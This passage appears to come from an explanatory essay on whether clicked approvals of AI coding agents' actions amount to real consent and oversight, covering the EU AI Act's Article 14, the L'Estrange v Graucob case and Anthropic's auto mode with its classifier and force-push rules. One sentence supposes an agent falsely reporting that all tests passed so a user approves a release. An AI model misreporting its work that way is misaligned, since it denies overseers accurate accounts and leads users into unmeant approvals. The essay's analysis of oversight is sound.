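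Users still have some responsibility. They decide which agent to use, what it can reach and whether to switch out of auto mode for risky work, and they benefit from the time it saves. Kunsman told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That standard is reasonable for the decision to use auto mode on a live system, but harsher when the classifier allows a command the user never saw, especially one they had no reason to expect.

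The EU's AI Act places some of the duty on the companies that make AI systems. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output.

Awareness may not be enough, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of security incidents were no more careful than the rest. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The nurses in Sydney carried out a similar independent double check in only 1 percent of the cases where their hospital required it.

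Article 14 doesn't cover most of the agents discussed here, because it applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, but generally not ones that book flights or edit code. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

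The article sets no minimum catch rate, so it's unclear exactly when a confirmation step becomes too weak to count as oversight. But it requires oversight to be effective, and a company would struggle to defend a confirmation step if it knew people were approving requests without reading them.

### Can a rubber stamp count as consent?

In law, people can be bound by an agreement they haven't read. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, and the court held her to it. The court's rule excluded cases of fraud or misrepresentation. A similar exception makes moral sense for agents. If an agent falsely reports that all tests have passed and the user approves a release, the user hasn't meaningfully agreed to release untested software.

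Being bound by an approval is also different from having wanted the action. Anthropic seems to make this distinction in its comparison of real sessions. It counted harm that users had not explicitly asked for even in sessions with manual approval, so it evidently didn't treat approving an action as requesting it.

Auto mode sets a stricter standard when a user gives permission in their own words. According to Anthropic's documentation, telling the agent "you can force-push" does not unblock a force push, a command that can overwrite a project's shared history. The user has to name the branch (the version of the project) that the agent may overwrite, and the permission normally covers only one force push. A permission prompt can contain the same details, but a user can click it without reading them, while a user who types the branch's name has to have at least thought of it.

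A reflexive approval can therefore authorise an action, but it is poor evidence that the person understood or wanted it. Consent to a general policy may be more meaningful. A developer who reads about auto mode, considers the risks and turns it on has thought about the decision more than someone clicking "yes" for the hundredth time that day. But now that auto mode is the default, many users never make that choice. In the terminal, Anthropic's software tells them about it once, in a notice at the top of a session, which they can ignore as easily as any other prompt.
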